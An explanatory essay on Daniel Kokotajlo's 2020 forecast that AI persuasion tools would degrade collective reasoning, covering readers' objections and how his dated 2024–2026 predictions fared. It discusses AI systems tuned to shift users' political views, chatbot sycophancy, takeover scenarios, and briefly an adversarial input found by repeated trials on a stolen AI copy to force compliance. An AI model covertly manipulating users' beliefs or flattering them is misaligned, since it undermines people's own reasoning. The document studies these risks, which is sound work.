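# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 forecast that AI persuasion tools would weaken collective reasoning

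## What the 2020 post forecast, and why

On 20 November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, published the essay *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that AI would make people and organisations better at changing one another's minds, that defences would improve too but not by enough, and that societies would become somewhat worse at working out what is true. He expected this to happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He marked the whole argument as speculation in his first line. The subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", is more dramatic than the text, and he later partly backed away from it when a reader questioned it.

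Kokotajlo was a doctoral student in philosophy before he joined AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. There he published *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020), a brainstorm of ways the world could be different by the time AGI arrives. The same year, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London organisation of about ten people that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, hired him. In its annual review, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) named "collective epistemic breakdown" as a subject its staff might explore in 2021, with persuasion tools as a possible cause. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and left after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AGI approached. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, now introduces him as executive director of the AI Futures Project.

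When Kokotajlo wrote the essay, OpenAI's newest language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, was GPT-3, then a few months old. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years later, on 30 November 2022, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports an experiment in which people in the United States read news articles of about 200 words and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 86% of the time when the machine was a deliberately poor model, but only 52% of the time with the largest version of GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. The result for GPT-3 was also 52% with articles of about 500 words. These results show that a machine could now produce text in bulk that readers would not recognise as a machine's,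 though not that GPT-3 could change anyone's mind.

In the essay, a persuasion tool is any technology that makes people or groups better at changing what others believe, value or do. Collective epistemology is how well a society or community, as a whole, notices problems and arrives at true beliefs. A country full of well-read people can still have poor collective epistemology if they cannot agree on what is going wrong. A meme is an idea, belief or value that spreads from person to person (the internet joke is a later, narrower sense of the word). Kokotajlo uses "ideology" to mean a cluster of memes that binds its holders together and competes with rival clusters for followers.

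Kokotajlo opened with quotations from other LessWrong writers, including Wei Dai, who had listed "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane" among possible AI disasters. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely. He expected progress in persuasion to be gradual and slow, and defences to improve as well, so the net result would be "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". He did not rule out something more extreme, especially if AI transformed the world over several years rather than in one sudden jump. He gave 5% credence to the idea that this problem was even more important than AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), but added, "It probably isn't." He also doubted that he or his colleagues could do much to stop it. He thought the forecast was useful mainly for planning, because an AI policy strategy that suits a clear-headed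 society may not suit a confused one.

That forecast is modest and hard to score. Kokotajlo gave no dates until later writing, and he gave no measure for telling a massive deterioration from a moderate one. A few paragraphs further into the post, he wrote that the balance "may shift heavily" towards persuasion before other kinds of transformative AI arrive. This is consistent with his opening, which gave his central expectation, because "may" describes only a possibility. But each passage on its own gives a different impression of the post.

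### The six kinds of tool

Kokotajlo described six kinds of persuasion tool, some already common in 2020 and others conjectural. Analyzers are methods that campaigns and advertisers use to find out what works: focus groups, demographic data, and A/B tests, which show two versions of a message to different people to see which does better. These were already widely used, and he imagined them improving and spreading to many more kinds of content. Feeders, also in wide use, are the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see in their daily news. He included Google Search because it affects what people find even when they look for information themselves. He thought fake news got too much of the attention and was fairly sure that selective reporting was a much bigger problem.

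Chatbots also existed, but they were not yet used to persuade people. Kokotajlo's example was XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reported more than 660 million users and an average of 23 conversation turns per session. The developers tuned XiaoIce to raise that average. They measured it over one to six months because a bot can prolong a single conversation with bland questions and then lose the user permanently.

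Kokotajlo worried that someone would take a chatbot with millions of daily users, which its owner already optimises to keep them talking, and retrain it to convince them that a certain government is good or that a certain conspiracy theory is false. He wrote that perhaps no one would do this, but he was not optimistic. XiaoIce is good evidence that a company can build a chatbot that keeps people talking and attract a huge audience. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, since Zhou and colleagues measured how long people kept talking, and someone can chat for 23 turns without changing an opinion.

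A persuasion coach reads its user's conversation with the target, along with whatever else the user knows about that person, and suggests what the user should say next. A language model that can't hold a good conversation itself might still coach well by predicting how the target will react. In November 2020 the coach was mostly an idea. In May 2021 Kokotajlo added a note to the essay about a New York Times tool for persuading people to get vaccinated, which he called a real-world example and a worrying precedent.

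Drugs were more speculative. Kokotajlo had heard rumours that scopolamine makes people suggestible. He did not vouch for them, but he could imagine chemists finding a mild drug that would work alongside the other tools. A persuader might slip it into someone's drink at dinner and then make the request the coach had rehearsed.

The post also lists the "Imperius Curse", named after the mind-control spell in the Harry Potter books. It is a sequence of words or other input that gets its target to agree to a request, or even to adopt an ideology. Kokotajlo presumed that it would not work on humans. It might work on AIs because, unlike people, they can be copied. An attacker who steals a copy of an AI can run it repeatedly on different inputs, find the one most likely to produce the wanted response, and use it on the original.

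### Why persuasion might outpace defence

Kokotajlo wrote that persuasion and the defences against it had both improved, and that it was unclear which had improved more. He expected persuasion tools to get better in the years ahead because they depend on data and AI, both of which were advancing quickly, with language models advancing fastest. A tool can also become very good at persuasion while remaining useless at most other work, so this improvement could come before AGI.

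He also appealed to history. The advantage has shifted back and forth between weapons and armour over the centuries, and persuasion arguably gained from the printing press, radio and the internet. Some people think the press helped cause Europe's religious wars and radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. This history is a fair reason to expect the balance to shift, but a weak reason to expect it to shift towards persuasion, since it could also shift the other way. Kokotajlo expected persuasion to gain partly because he had the impression that collective epistemology had worsened over the previous decade or so, despite Wikipedia and search engines, but he offered no data for this.

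The more interesting reasons concern what language models make possible. Engineers can train a system only towards something they can measure, and for years the easy measurements were things like clicks and minutes of attention. A language model can read what people write and estimate where they stand politically. A developer can then optimize for political shifts the way XiaoIce's developers optimized for conversation turns, by sending messages, estimating from the replies how far people have moved, and keeping whatever worked. The estimate may mislead, because a system that learns from it will get better at changing what people write, which is not always what they believe.

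The same loop also lets persuasion tools adapt quickly. People grow wise to propaganda, which Kokotajlo counted as one of the ways defences had strengthened. Past propagandists learned of this late and from noisy signals, if at all. A tool in constant contact with a whole population could detect it quickly and adjust. But defenders can build fast loops as well, such as a filter that learns from the millions of messages it reads. Kokotajlo gave ten specific reasons for expecting better persuasion and no comparable account of better defence, so his conclusion that persuasion would come out ahead rests on an incomplete comparison.

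Kokotajlo guessed that persuasion could get much better. He reasoned that some strategies, like a complicated engine, work only after long refinement. A human persuader never has enough conversations with similar people to refine them, but an AI with access to millions of conversations might. In his example, the tool prompts people in a certain demographic to consider a philosophical argument and reject it, then challenges them to justify a related prejudice, which flusters 90% of them. It makes sympathetic noises and changes the subject. A week later it makes the intended argument, and half of them go along with it, compared with 10% who would have done so anyway. He made up these percentages and cited no case of such a script working.

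*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay by Beth Barnes that draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, gives a serious reason to doubt Kokotajlo's guess. Barnes noted that on evolutionary grounds there should be no easy way for an untrusted party to manipulate a human. She also thought that people had probably exaggerated the impact of persuasion on social media. Still, she found it plausible that advances in generating text and video would make short interactions far more persuasive before AGI. Her evolutionary argument doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's guess, because evolution would have prepared people for tricks that other humans could stumble on, and he was talking about tricks that take an enormous number of trials to find. Whether any exist is an empirical question, and in 2020 he had only an intuition about it.

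Kokotajlo also raised the possibility of an "overhang", in which fast progress is available only because nobody has seriously tried to make it. His example was persuasion drugs. Searching for one is costly and immoral, and the search may fail, which perhaps explains why few have attempted it outside cases like MKULTRA, the CIA's mind-control experiments. As technology lowers the cost, somebody eventually tries it and gets quick results, and richer imitators follow. Kokotajlo thought something similar might hold for persuasion tools in general. It would if scruples and risk have been holding people back, but political campaigns and advertisers have readily paid for focus groups, so the argument looks stronger for drugs than for analyzers.

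His last consideration was that the tools need not be very good. He wrote that it would be a big deal if an analyzer gave a group's memes a 10% higher replication rate, or if a coach made a request 30% more likely to succeed. Whether gains of that size matter depends on how they accumulate and who gets them.

### From better tools to fewer ideologies

Kokotajlo considered the effect on ideologies the most important one. He compared the world's memes to a biological ecosystem, in which some are widespread, some keep to a niche, a few are dying out, and many are in an equilibrium that lasts until the climate changes. Persuasion tools would be such a change. An ideology's adherents could use them to strengthen one another against rival ideas or to win converts. Ideologies would then be harder to dislodge and would spread more easily.

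Kokotajlo thought persuasion tools would likely lead to "a rapid transition to a world with fewer, more powerful ideologies". He granted that the balance of power among ideologies might not change if all of them got equally powerful tools, but he thought equal access was unrealistic. Larger ideologies are likely to have more money and data with which to build better tools, and the tools improve as more people use them, so an early lead tends to grow. The remaining ideologies might also be more unified, because whoever controls a central tool can standardise the message and prevent schisms.

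Kokotajlo predicted that society would consolidate around a few strong ideologies. People sometimes remember the essay as a warning that society would splinter into more and more camps. The confusion is understandable, since a society with only a few ideologies may still be bitterly divided. But evidence of two large hostile blocs is not evidence of two hundred small ones, or vice versa.

A calculation that is not in the essay shows how this step works. Suppose two ideologies start with equal numbers of adherents, and in every round of spreading one multiplies its numbers by a factor 10% larger than its rival's. After *n* rounds it is 1.1ⁿ times as large as the rival, so its share of all adherents is 1.1ⁿ ÷ (1.1ⁿ + 1), or about 72% after 10 rounds and 87% after 20. If both grow by the same factor, each keeps half of the adherents, however powerful the tools become.

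Returns to size make the drift faster. If the advantage grows by one percentage point a round, from 10% in the first round to 19% in the tenth, the leader has about 79% after 10 rounds instead of 72%. If the advantage instead stays at 10% and the rival obtains equally good tools after round five, the drift stops and the leader keeps about 62%.

The example also reconciles Kokotajlo's claims that the tools would improve slowly and that the transition would be rapid, because a small edge can have a large effect if it lasts long enough to compound. But the speed of the transition depends on the length of a round, which he did not specify. A round could be a week of social media posts or a generation of children raised in a faith. The edge will also not last if everyone can soon buy the same tools.

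The arithmetic leaves out stickiness, the difficulty of leaving an ideology once one holds it. If the members of a small ideology hardly ever leave, a larger rival will struggle to absorb them. Tools that strengthen believers' commitment could therefore preserve many ideologies, even while tools that win converts reduce the number. Kokotajlo expected both kinds of use and concluded that the number would fall, though he later softened this view in reply to a reader.

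### The harms, and an earlier point of no return

Kokotajlo called the weakening of collective reasoning an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes the destruction of humanity's future more likely without directly causing it. A society that gets worse at noticing and solving problems will also get worse at dealing with the problems of AI, and this decline would happen just when those problems need solving. Ideological conflict does damage even without violence, as when people suppress inconvenient science or refuse a compromise that would benefit both sides. He thought it would be almost as bad if reasoning decayed only among people working on AI risk, or only in the communities they were trying to influence.

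Kokotajlo had connected persuasion tools to AI timelines a month earlier, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (21 October 2020). He argued that the date to worry about is the point of no return, after which people who want to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it much. This may come years before any AI is visibly in charge. Persuasion tools were one of his three examples of how it could happen. In that scenario, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but politics has become so tribal that there is no hope of getting governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Factions with more money and data have better tools, so they dominate the attention of both. Worse collective reasoning can therefore bring the point of no return forward even if AGI arrives no sooner.

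Kokotajlo also listed more familiar dangers. Worse collective reasoning could raise the risk of a third world war, revolutions, sectarian conflict and terrorism. Advertising, scams and the propaganda of authoritarian regimes would become more effective, and whoever controlled the tools would gain money and power. A community's chat logs and emails would become more valuable, because its leaders could use them to strengthen loyalty and outsiders could use them against the community. Kokotajlo thought someone could already build a computer virus that used GPT-3 to talk people into revealing secrets, as con artists do over the phone. He did not know whether GPT-3 was clever enough for this to work.

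He also suggested that democracies might be at a major disadvantage against totalitarian states. He said there were many reasons for this and gave one, that techniques for sowing division would probably grow more powerful alongside persuasion tools. This assumes that democracies are more exposed to such techniques, which he did not argue for.

Kokotajlo also considered the hopeful possibility that, if every side of a debate has powerful software for making arguments, the correct side will win more often and the truth will "rise to the top". He thought this unlikely, because it did not seem to have happened during two decades of widespread internet use, big data and AI. He had already used a similar impression to argue that the balance was tilting towards persuasion, so a reader who thinks public reasoning held up well in the years before 2020 has grounds to doubt both claims. He did allow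 that people might bring about the hopeful outcome in some domains by setting the rules of the debate.

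## Objections from readers, and Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo posted the essay on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do good as effectively as possible, and argued with readers in the comments. He conceded two points that seem central, about the number of ideologies and the word "takeover", but barely changed his view that public reasoning would get worse.

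### Fewer ideologies, or stickier ones

One reader pointed out that persuasion tools could do damage by making each ideology harder to leave, even if they didn't reduce the number of ideologies. Debate would suffer, and people on different sides would trust fewer of the same sources. The reader compared this to the Covid pandemic, when some people refused vaccines and masks partly because they distrusted public health advice. Kokotajlo called this a good point and replied, "perhaps I was wrong to emphasize the change in number of ideologies."

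Tools that strengthen people's commitment to their current ideology would slow the consolidation that Kokotajlo forecast. Suppose a large ideology takes 2% of a small rival's members in each round of persuasion. After 20 rounds, the rival has 67% of its original members. If these tools halve the loss to 1% per round, it keeps 82%, and if tools that win converts double the loss to 4%, it keeps 44%. The outcome depends on which kind of tool improves faster, and Kokotajlo had no evidence about that.

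His concern still applies after this concession, since a society split into ten ideologies whose members never listen to one another may handle a new problem as badly as one split into two. But the forecast becomes harder to test, because it would fit either a fall in the number of ideologies or a constant number with less movement between them. Testing the revised version requires data on how often people switch. *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes's 2021 report, gives a figure of about 5% for Americans who moved between Republican and Democratic leanings from 2011 to 2017. By that measure, Americans rarely changed political allegiance even before persuasive language models existed.

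### The splintering version

Clarke and Whittlestone wrote in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) that if many groups used persuasion tools to promote many ideas, the world might splinter into isolated "epistemic communities" with little dialogue between them. They cite Kokotajlo's essay for the prediction that these tools will tailor their messages to each user. They thought personalised online content could also cause this splintering by strengthening filter bubbles, which mostly show people what fits one outlook. Their example of vaccine and mask hesitancy and their worry about "credible multipartisan sources" also appear in the reader's comment about stickiness, so the paper and the comment may well have a common origin.

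Kokotajlo's assumptions about who would have the tools differed from Clarke and Whittlestone's. He expected large ideologies to have better tools and absorb their rivals. They imagined many groups using the tools. Their scenario is closer to equal access, which he thought unrealistic. Neither side offered evidence about who would have access.

PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, reproduces the passage under the heading *Widespread use of persuasive tools contributes to splintered epistemic communities*, which omits the original's "could". One possible explanation for the confusion is that people read this version and remembered it as a forecast of fragmentation.

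### Whether this is an "AI takeover"

The reader who raised stickiness also asked about the subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" To this reader, the essay seemed to describe a risk factor, or a way for some people to gain power over others, and an AI without goals would have no reason to want to take over. Kokotajlo replied that the phrase was a mistake. He could not remember why he had chosen it and guessed that he had been alluding to his earlier essay on the point of no return. The copy on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo worked, keeps "takeover" but changes the rest to "without takeoff or agency".

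He then used a story to defend a weak sense of "takeover". In the first version, an AGI persuades a group of people to conquer the world and fill it with paperclips, a stock example of a worthless goal. Humans do the fighting, research and management, but they are carrying out the AGI's plans, so it would be fair to call this an AI takeover. In the second version, the AI is only a persuasion tool, and humans do the planning too. Some people set the tool to promote paperclips, try it on themselves as a joke, and find that it works. While they are still enthusiastic, they decide to keep using it so that their enthusiasm never fades, and they set out to conquer the world as in the first version. Kokotajlo thought this counted as a takeover too, because an AI had made people reshape the world according to inhuman values.

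Kokotajlo admitted that the paperclip version was wildly unrealistic, but he expected many people to use persuasion tools on themselves to strengthen their faith in what they already believed. Since everyone is wrong about something, they would be entrenching their own mistakes. This does little to support the subtitle, because people would be choosing the ideology and the tool would only strengthen it. It does add to the essay's account of the danger, because rules against deception can protect people from tools that others use on them, but not from tools they choose to use on themselves.

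### Which values would win

Another commenter saw the problem as broader than AI. In any environment, some values, which the commenter called "attractive", spread more easily than others. A new technology may change which values are attractive, but probably not by much, so the values that spread would mostly be ones that are already common. The commenter thought the deeper problem was that people have no particular reason to like the values a given path of technology happens to favour, and that this holds for any change in how people deliberate. The commenter also argued that persuasiveness matters relative to how good people are at everything else that shapes the future. If persuasiveness mattered on its own, education would be alarming, because it too makes people better at arguing.

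Kokotajlo agreed that the essay was about competition among memes, but he doubted that the winners would be familiar. Memes adapt much faster than species, which take thousands of years or more, but if AI transforms the world within a few years, the environment may still change before the memes best suited to it have appeared and spread. He said he did not know the mathematics behind this. The tools described in his essay complicate the reply, because by learning constantly from a whole population they would also speed up the adaptation of memes. He acknowledged that this adaptation was speeding up but did not estimate by how much.

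Kokotajlo replied that education had not made people noticeably more rational as a group in the previous 20 years. This reply does not address how persuasion compares with other skills. The AI progress that improves persuasion also improves research, engineering and teaching, and he had looked only at persuasion.

### Which defences

Kokotajlo had written several times that defences would improve, and a commenter asked what he had in mind. The commenter could think of only two that would work in the long run. People could work out what makes a philosophical argument correct, so that their AIs could filter out arguments that are merely persuasive. Or they could withdraw into groups of trusted humans and AIs and block everything from outside. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run. For the nearer future he suggested AI debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge,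 though he was not confident it would work. He also mentioned Wikipedia and the internet's searchable record of past conversations.

Barnes discussed defences more fully. Developers could avoid building very persuasive systems, or society could learn to recognise manipulative ones and ban or label them. People could use AI filters to screen what they read, learn critical thinking, or use tests that show whether they are talking to a human. She was most hopeful about recognising manipulation and building filters, and doubted that training people would be enough as AI improved. But it is easier to train AI to be persuasive than to be correct, because a developer can ask ordinary people whether a text convinced them but needs experts to check whether it was correct. A commenter on her report added that this gap is widest in philosophy, where there is no agreed test of correctness.

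Barnes thought that once persuasive systems were common, the people who controlled them could capture any scheme for certifying AI as truthful, so trusted filters would have to come first. People could withdraw into closed groups without such filters, which makes this the most likely defence if the others fail. It would also produce the isolated communities that Clarke and Whittlestone feared. Barnes expected parents to withdraw in this way, letting their children see only material that matched the family's ideology for fear that another group's AI would manipulate them.

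### Print, radio and the long run

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that new media tend to become more truthful over time. In the commenter's view, one or a few factions control a medium at first, but others later join and start a slow debate, which favours the truth because people want to know it and find it convincing. Kokotajlo replied with the essay's examples of print and radio, though he did not know whether their benefits had outweighed their harms. He thought science, business and even sports betting were broadly oriented towards truth, but religion and politics were not.

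The commenter expected more reasonable voices to enter social media. Kokotajlo asked when this would happen, since almost the whole world was already there. The commenter replied that some factions had learned to use social media earlier than others, and that the rest would catch up. This is a fair answer, because people can have accounts without knowing how to argue on social media. But even if the commenter is right about the long run, Kokotajlo's forecast concerns the years before AGI. Europe's religious wars continued for well over a century after Gutenberg began printing, and a recovery that slow would come too late to help in those years.

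### Doubts about motive and exposure

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished two claims that people often confuse: that recommendation algorithms polarise people as a side effect of keeping their attention, and that someone will deliberately build AI to persuade. He was confident that deliberate persuasion would eventually be possible, but not that people would pursue it or that it would have the effects Kokotajlo feared. He considered armchair theories about technologies with billions of users only slightly better than random guesses. He also suspected that AI would help fact-checkers more than propagandists, because people prefer stirring up controversy to checking facts and an AI has no such preference.

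Kokotajlo said he was not at all confident about the side effect either. He was worried about deliberate propaganda. He predicted that the Chinese government and the Western left and right would each build AI to fight propaganda, with blind spots for their own. Shah thought such systems might still do good if they answered sceptics with sound arguments in terms the sceptics accepted. Neither had data, and they agreed that someone should check the assumptions.

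Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pressed the question of motive further in the discussion of *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), his essay on when transformative AI might arrive. He argued that websites mostly try to hold attention because it is easy to measure and brings in revenue, whereas persuasion is harder to measure and needs a subsidy. He also guessed that testing messages on an audience brings a large gain at first and much smaller gains later. This weakens Kokotajlo's inference from a chatbot that keeps people talking to one that converts them, since the owner would need a reason to give up revenue. But governments and ideological groups do have such reasons, and Barnes put worldwide spending on propaganda at perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, without finding a reliable estimate.

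Karnofsky also doubted that public reasoning had been better in the past. He guessed that societies' ability to recognise and handle new problems had risen and fallen throughout history, in ways that would be hard to predict from any one technology. He thought 2021 looked something like a golden age, with little conformism or censorship by historical standards. Kokotajlo agreed that this ability had risen and fallen, but thought it was a golden age only for people who could resist propaganda. He said the graduate school friends whose politics he found most extreme were generally the best informed. He also conceded that most of the improvement in propaganda and censorship would come from sources other than AI, such as mass data collection. That is a large concession for an essay about AI, but collective reasoning could still decline as he predicted.

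The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, that chatbot propaganda would change few beliefs because people already have plenty of arguments available. Skilled writers already produce more anti-vaccine material than most people will ever read, so a million automated copies would add little. He thought a chatbot that posed as a friend for months would be more dangerous, but he expected people to screen out strangers, as well-known writers already do, and websites to require proof that users are human. A company would also risk a furious backlash if someone discovered that a friend they had known for a year was an advertisement. He gave 95% odds that in 2030 fewer than 10% of his readers would report having had a good friend for over a month who was secretly a chatbot.

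These arguments apply best to disguised bots, and less well to an assistant that people know is an AI and consult anyway. Alexander's larger fear was also closer to Kokotajlo's than his scepticism suggests. He thought governments and big companies would have the best bots and would use them to entrench established views and drown out dissent. If so, there would be fewer strong ideologies.

### Time spent with AI

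Barnes agreed that short political messages have small effects, but she raised a kind of persuasion that Alexander's case leaves out. Friends and partners probably influence people far more, and their influence is limited by the time it takes, which an AI has. She described an AI companion that, after some months, would affect a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated spouse. She also described an assistant that proves reliable on everyday facts, so its user comes to trust it on questions they cannot check and lets it summarise the news.

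She gave each of these a 30% chance of being technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, assuming about $100 million of dedicated effort. She gave 15% to an AI that could get a person to trust it over all other sources, even after a warning that it might lie. She called the numbers "very made-up". At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute training conversations with people who then report their opinions, but those opinions may not last or affect what people do.

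Barnes expected persuasive AI to pass ideologies on more faithfully and so to favour those that spread aggressively. At the extreme, she foresaw stable authoritarianism and groups sealed off from one another. These outcomes cover both the consolidation Kokotajlo described and the later version, which involved splintering. She judged the threat about a tenth as large as the threat from failing to align AI. Kokotajlo largely agreed with her report, but thought it dwelt on exotic chatbots and neglected ordinary propaganda and recommendation systems.

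*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites Barnes, gives a more hopeful forecast that AI's overall effect on reasoning will be positive. It still warns that AI propaganda could spoil AI tools that would otherwise help people reason. Alexander's objections do not address this harm, which could occur even if the propaganda changed nobody's views.

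## The dated forecasts for 2024 to 2026, and what happened

The 2020 essay gave no dates, but Kokotajlo supplied some the following year. Most are in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a fictional history of 2022 to 2026 that he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it one year at a time, assuming that everything he had described for earlier years had happened. It was the most plausible detailed story he could come up with, and he fully expected the real world to depart from it quickly.

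The story is now well known for its correct predictions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a later scenario about superhuman AI, credits it with foreseeing models that reason step by step in text, $100 million training runs and sweeping American limits on chip exports. The story's predictions about propaganda have been much less accurate than these predictions about technology and trade.

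### The story's 2024 and 2026

By 2024 in the story, companies and governments are fine-tuning large models to persuade people. Russia and others use language models to produce far more of the propaganda they already post under false identities. Kokotajlo wrote that most Americans got their news from sites like Twitter and Reddit. He then added a note agreeing with the researcher Katja Grace that this was probably an exaggeration, because many people over 40 relied on television, radio and print.

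The analyzers from his earlier essay also improve. Publishers that once tested two headlines against each other now test different opening paragraphs, and a language model trained on the results writes new ones. Some developers also poll people at random to learn which content moves its audience towards a chosen view, and reward the model for producing more of it. The first major use of this method, in 2022, is to reduce vaccine hesitancy. Political campaigns use the method heavily before the 2024 election, which Kamala Harris wins in the story.

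Censorship also spreads in the forecast. Neural networks scan posts for hate speech and a growing list of other things. The algorithm that chooses what users see is rewarded for making them less likely to write something worth censoring in the next 48 hours. Chatbots used to avoid controversial topics by changing the subject, but companies now train them partly on whether they persuade users to adopt better views. China pursues all this more eagerly than the West.

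In the forecast for 2026, many countries have rules against AI propaganda, but the rules are patchy and poorly enforced. A rule might cover advertisers and exempt political campaigns, or cover Facebook and exempt the New York Times. A few very large filter bubbles are replacing many small ones. The internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions without noticing. Western governments are deadlocked, and people call it a miracle that the United States is not in a civil war.

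This prediction repeats the 2020 forecast of fewer, stronger ideologies but adds a date and another cause. Kokotajlo argued that the neural networks used for censorship and propaganda are expensive and hard to build, so small companies will use Google's and accept their slant. In the story, Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" alternative with its own email program, social network and payment processor. Because they are short of money and engineers, the alternative is full of bugs and its propaganda is years out of date.

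### Two exchanges about timing

A year after the 2020 essay, a reader reviewed it, noted that it contained no concrete predictions, and worked out four that seemed to follow from it:

- More than 100 million people in the United States and the European Union would use chatbots regularly, for example more than once a week.
- It would come out that a government had spent more than $1 billion on automating propaganda.
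- Online ideological conflicts would spill over into the real world more often.
- The internet would break up into walled gardens, such as a Chinese one and separate ones for the American left and right.

The reviewer did not think the chatbot prediction had come true yet, and knew nobody who had used a chatbot for fun for more than an afternoon.

Kokotajlo thought the predictions were reasonable but said he had not meant to imply that they would come true within two years. He was "thinking more like five years", which puts the deadline in 2025 or 2026. He was unsure whether a single government would ever spend $1 billion in this way, or whether chatbots would ever become a big deal. He wrote that the best persuasion tools of the time were not chatbots and might never be.

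In his reply to Barnes's report on AI persuasion, Kokotajlo asked her to consider a "mundane" scenario in which AI has made censorship a hundred times cheaper by 2026, so that one censor with AI assistants can do what once took hundreds or thousands of people. Journalists, speechwriters and platforms with the latest AI also produce content that is twice as persuasive as similar content in 2020. He supposed, as an illustration, that each weekly hour of partisan content in 2020 moved a person two percentile points along the political spectrum. Someone who consumed five hours a week would then have moved 10 points in 2020 and would move 20 with the new tools.

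He made up the two points and did not say how likely the scenario was. He used it to argue that propaganda could become dangerous without any impressive new chatbot. He also said he would love to see someone measure the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time, which would be the proper way to test these numbers.

### Chatbot use and the divided internet

The prediction about chatbots, which Kokotajlo had been reluctant to adopt, has come true most clearly. In his own story, hundreds of millions of people talk to them regularly by 2026. When Collier (2026) interviewed him about the story for the magazine Asterisk, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said the real number was already in the billions. Chatbots therefore have the kind of audience he worried about in 2020, and it is far larger than XiaoIce's, though its size doesn't show whether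 anyone is using chatbots for propaganda.

The four territories have not appeared in the form he described. Some social networks now have a clear political leaning, including Gab, Truth Social and Bluesky, and Elon Musk bought Twitter and turned it into X. But Kokotajlo pointed out to Collier that plenty of leftists still use X. He said he would have claimed success if the split between X and Bluesky had gone further.

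In 2021 a commenter objected that an internet divided into territories sounded like a longer-term change, and Kokotajlo conceded that a complete set of right-wing services by 2024 was probably too bold a forecast. In 2022 the fundraising site GoFundMe froze donations to a protest by Canadian truckers, and supporters moved to GiveSendGo, a site apparently built and run by Christians. Kokotajlo counted this as an early instance of the split he had forecast.

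In that exchange he also said that the internet already had two territories, one controlled by the Chinese Communist Party and the other loosely controlled by Western technology companies. So one of the four territories he forecast, the Chinese one, already existed. Russia moved closer to having its own in March 2022, when it blocked Facebook and Instagram after invading Ukraine, but it did so by government order.

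The forecast was about what AI would do, so the cause of any split matters. In the story, people sort themselves into territories because AI makes the internet easier to personalise and censor, and because small companies depend on large companies' models. Collier thought this basically had not happened, and Kokotajlo agreed that the new networks had not needed a push from technology. Even a complete split between X and Bluesky would have been weak evidence for his theory, since X's change of owner could explain it.

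### Whether chatbots took sides

Kokotajlo also expected each territory to have chatbots that shared its politics. Collier's impression was that models, including Chinese ones, give very similar answers to many controversial questions. A Chinese developer had told her that the Communist Party's line is a crude outer layer on models that otherwise reflect the same training data as everyone else's. She thinks Musk's company xAI has had limited success in its attempts to make its chatbot, Grok, less liberal. If she is right, training all these models on the same text makes the division Kokotajlo forecast less likely.

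Kokotajlo found this plausible but thought the models' answers were the wrong place to look. He said that training Grok to talk about "white genocide" backfires horribly because it is so obvious, and that anyone seriously trying to win votes for Republicans would tilt the model very slightly. He compared this to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users, which shows up in a general pattern of behaviour rather than in any one sentence. Researchers would have to study the effect on users, so a test that compares political answers could miss the tilt.

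He did not think the companies were doing this. No whistleblower had come forward, and the companies seemed to be avoiding commitment to any one political faction. They would also have to measure whether a user's opinions were changing before they could train a model to change them. Collier thought this would be very hard to do quickly enough for training, and Kokotajlo added that it would be especially hard for a company with less data than Google. This is a significant admission because one of his best arguments in 2020 was that language models would supply this measurement.

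Kokotajlo also told Collier that partisan chatbots were not his main threat model. This is consistent with his exchanges in 2021, when he said that other tools mattered more. But chatbots that nudge people's opinions are on the story's list for 2024, so their apparent absence still counts against the story.

### Propaganda and censorship out of public view

It is harder to say whether campaigns and governments have used AI to shape opinion in the other ways he described. Kokotajlo said that everything on his list was technically possible and that he had heard of some of it being done. Someone at OpenAI had told him that, in their opinion, the product teams were basically training ChatGPT to keep users and sell subscriptions. This secondhand opinion concerns keeping customers and does not show that anyone is training a model to spread a political view.

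No one has tested Kokotajlo's claim, as he stated it, that propaganda would become twice as persuasive. King's College London reports that in election experiments, short conversations with an AI shifted voters' preferences more than typical video advertisements do. This shows that a chatbot can persuade people who agree to talk to it, but Kokotajlo was comparing older and newer versions of the same kind of content, such as news articles and recommended posts, as people encounter them in daily life.

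The influence of bots is also unclear. Collier was sure there were many on X but unsure whether they mattered much to political debate. Kokotajlo said the people who run the bot farms know, but they do not publish papers. Collier added that the platforms probably have data too, but X is not sharing it. Kokotajlo admitted that he reads comments on Reddit and Twitter to find out what ordinary people think, although he knows how easily bots could mislead him. A campaign could exploit this habit by making an opinion look common, without winning any arguments.

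Kokotajlo's story began with Russia expanding its existing operations, but he later learned that Russian disinformation in the 2016 American election had probably mattered less than he had thought. If the original campaign had little effect, producing much more of the same material may not have much effect either.

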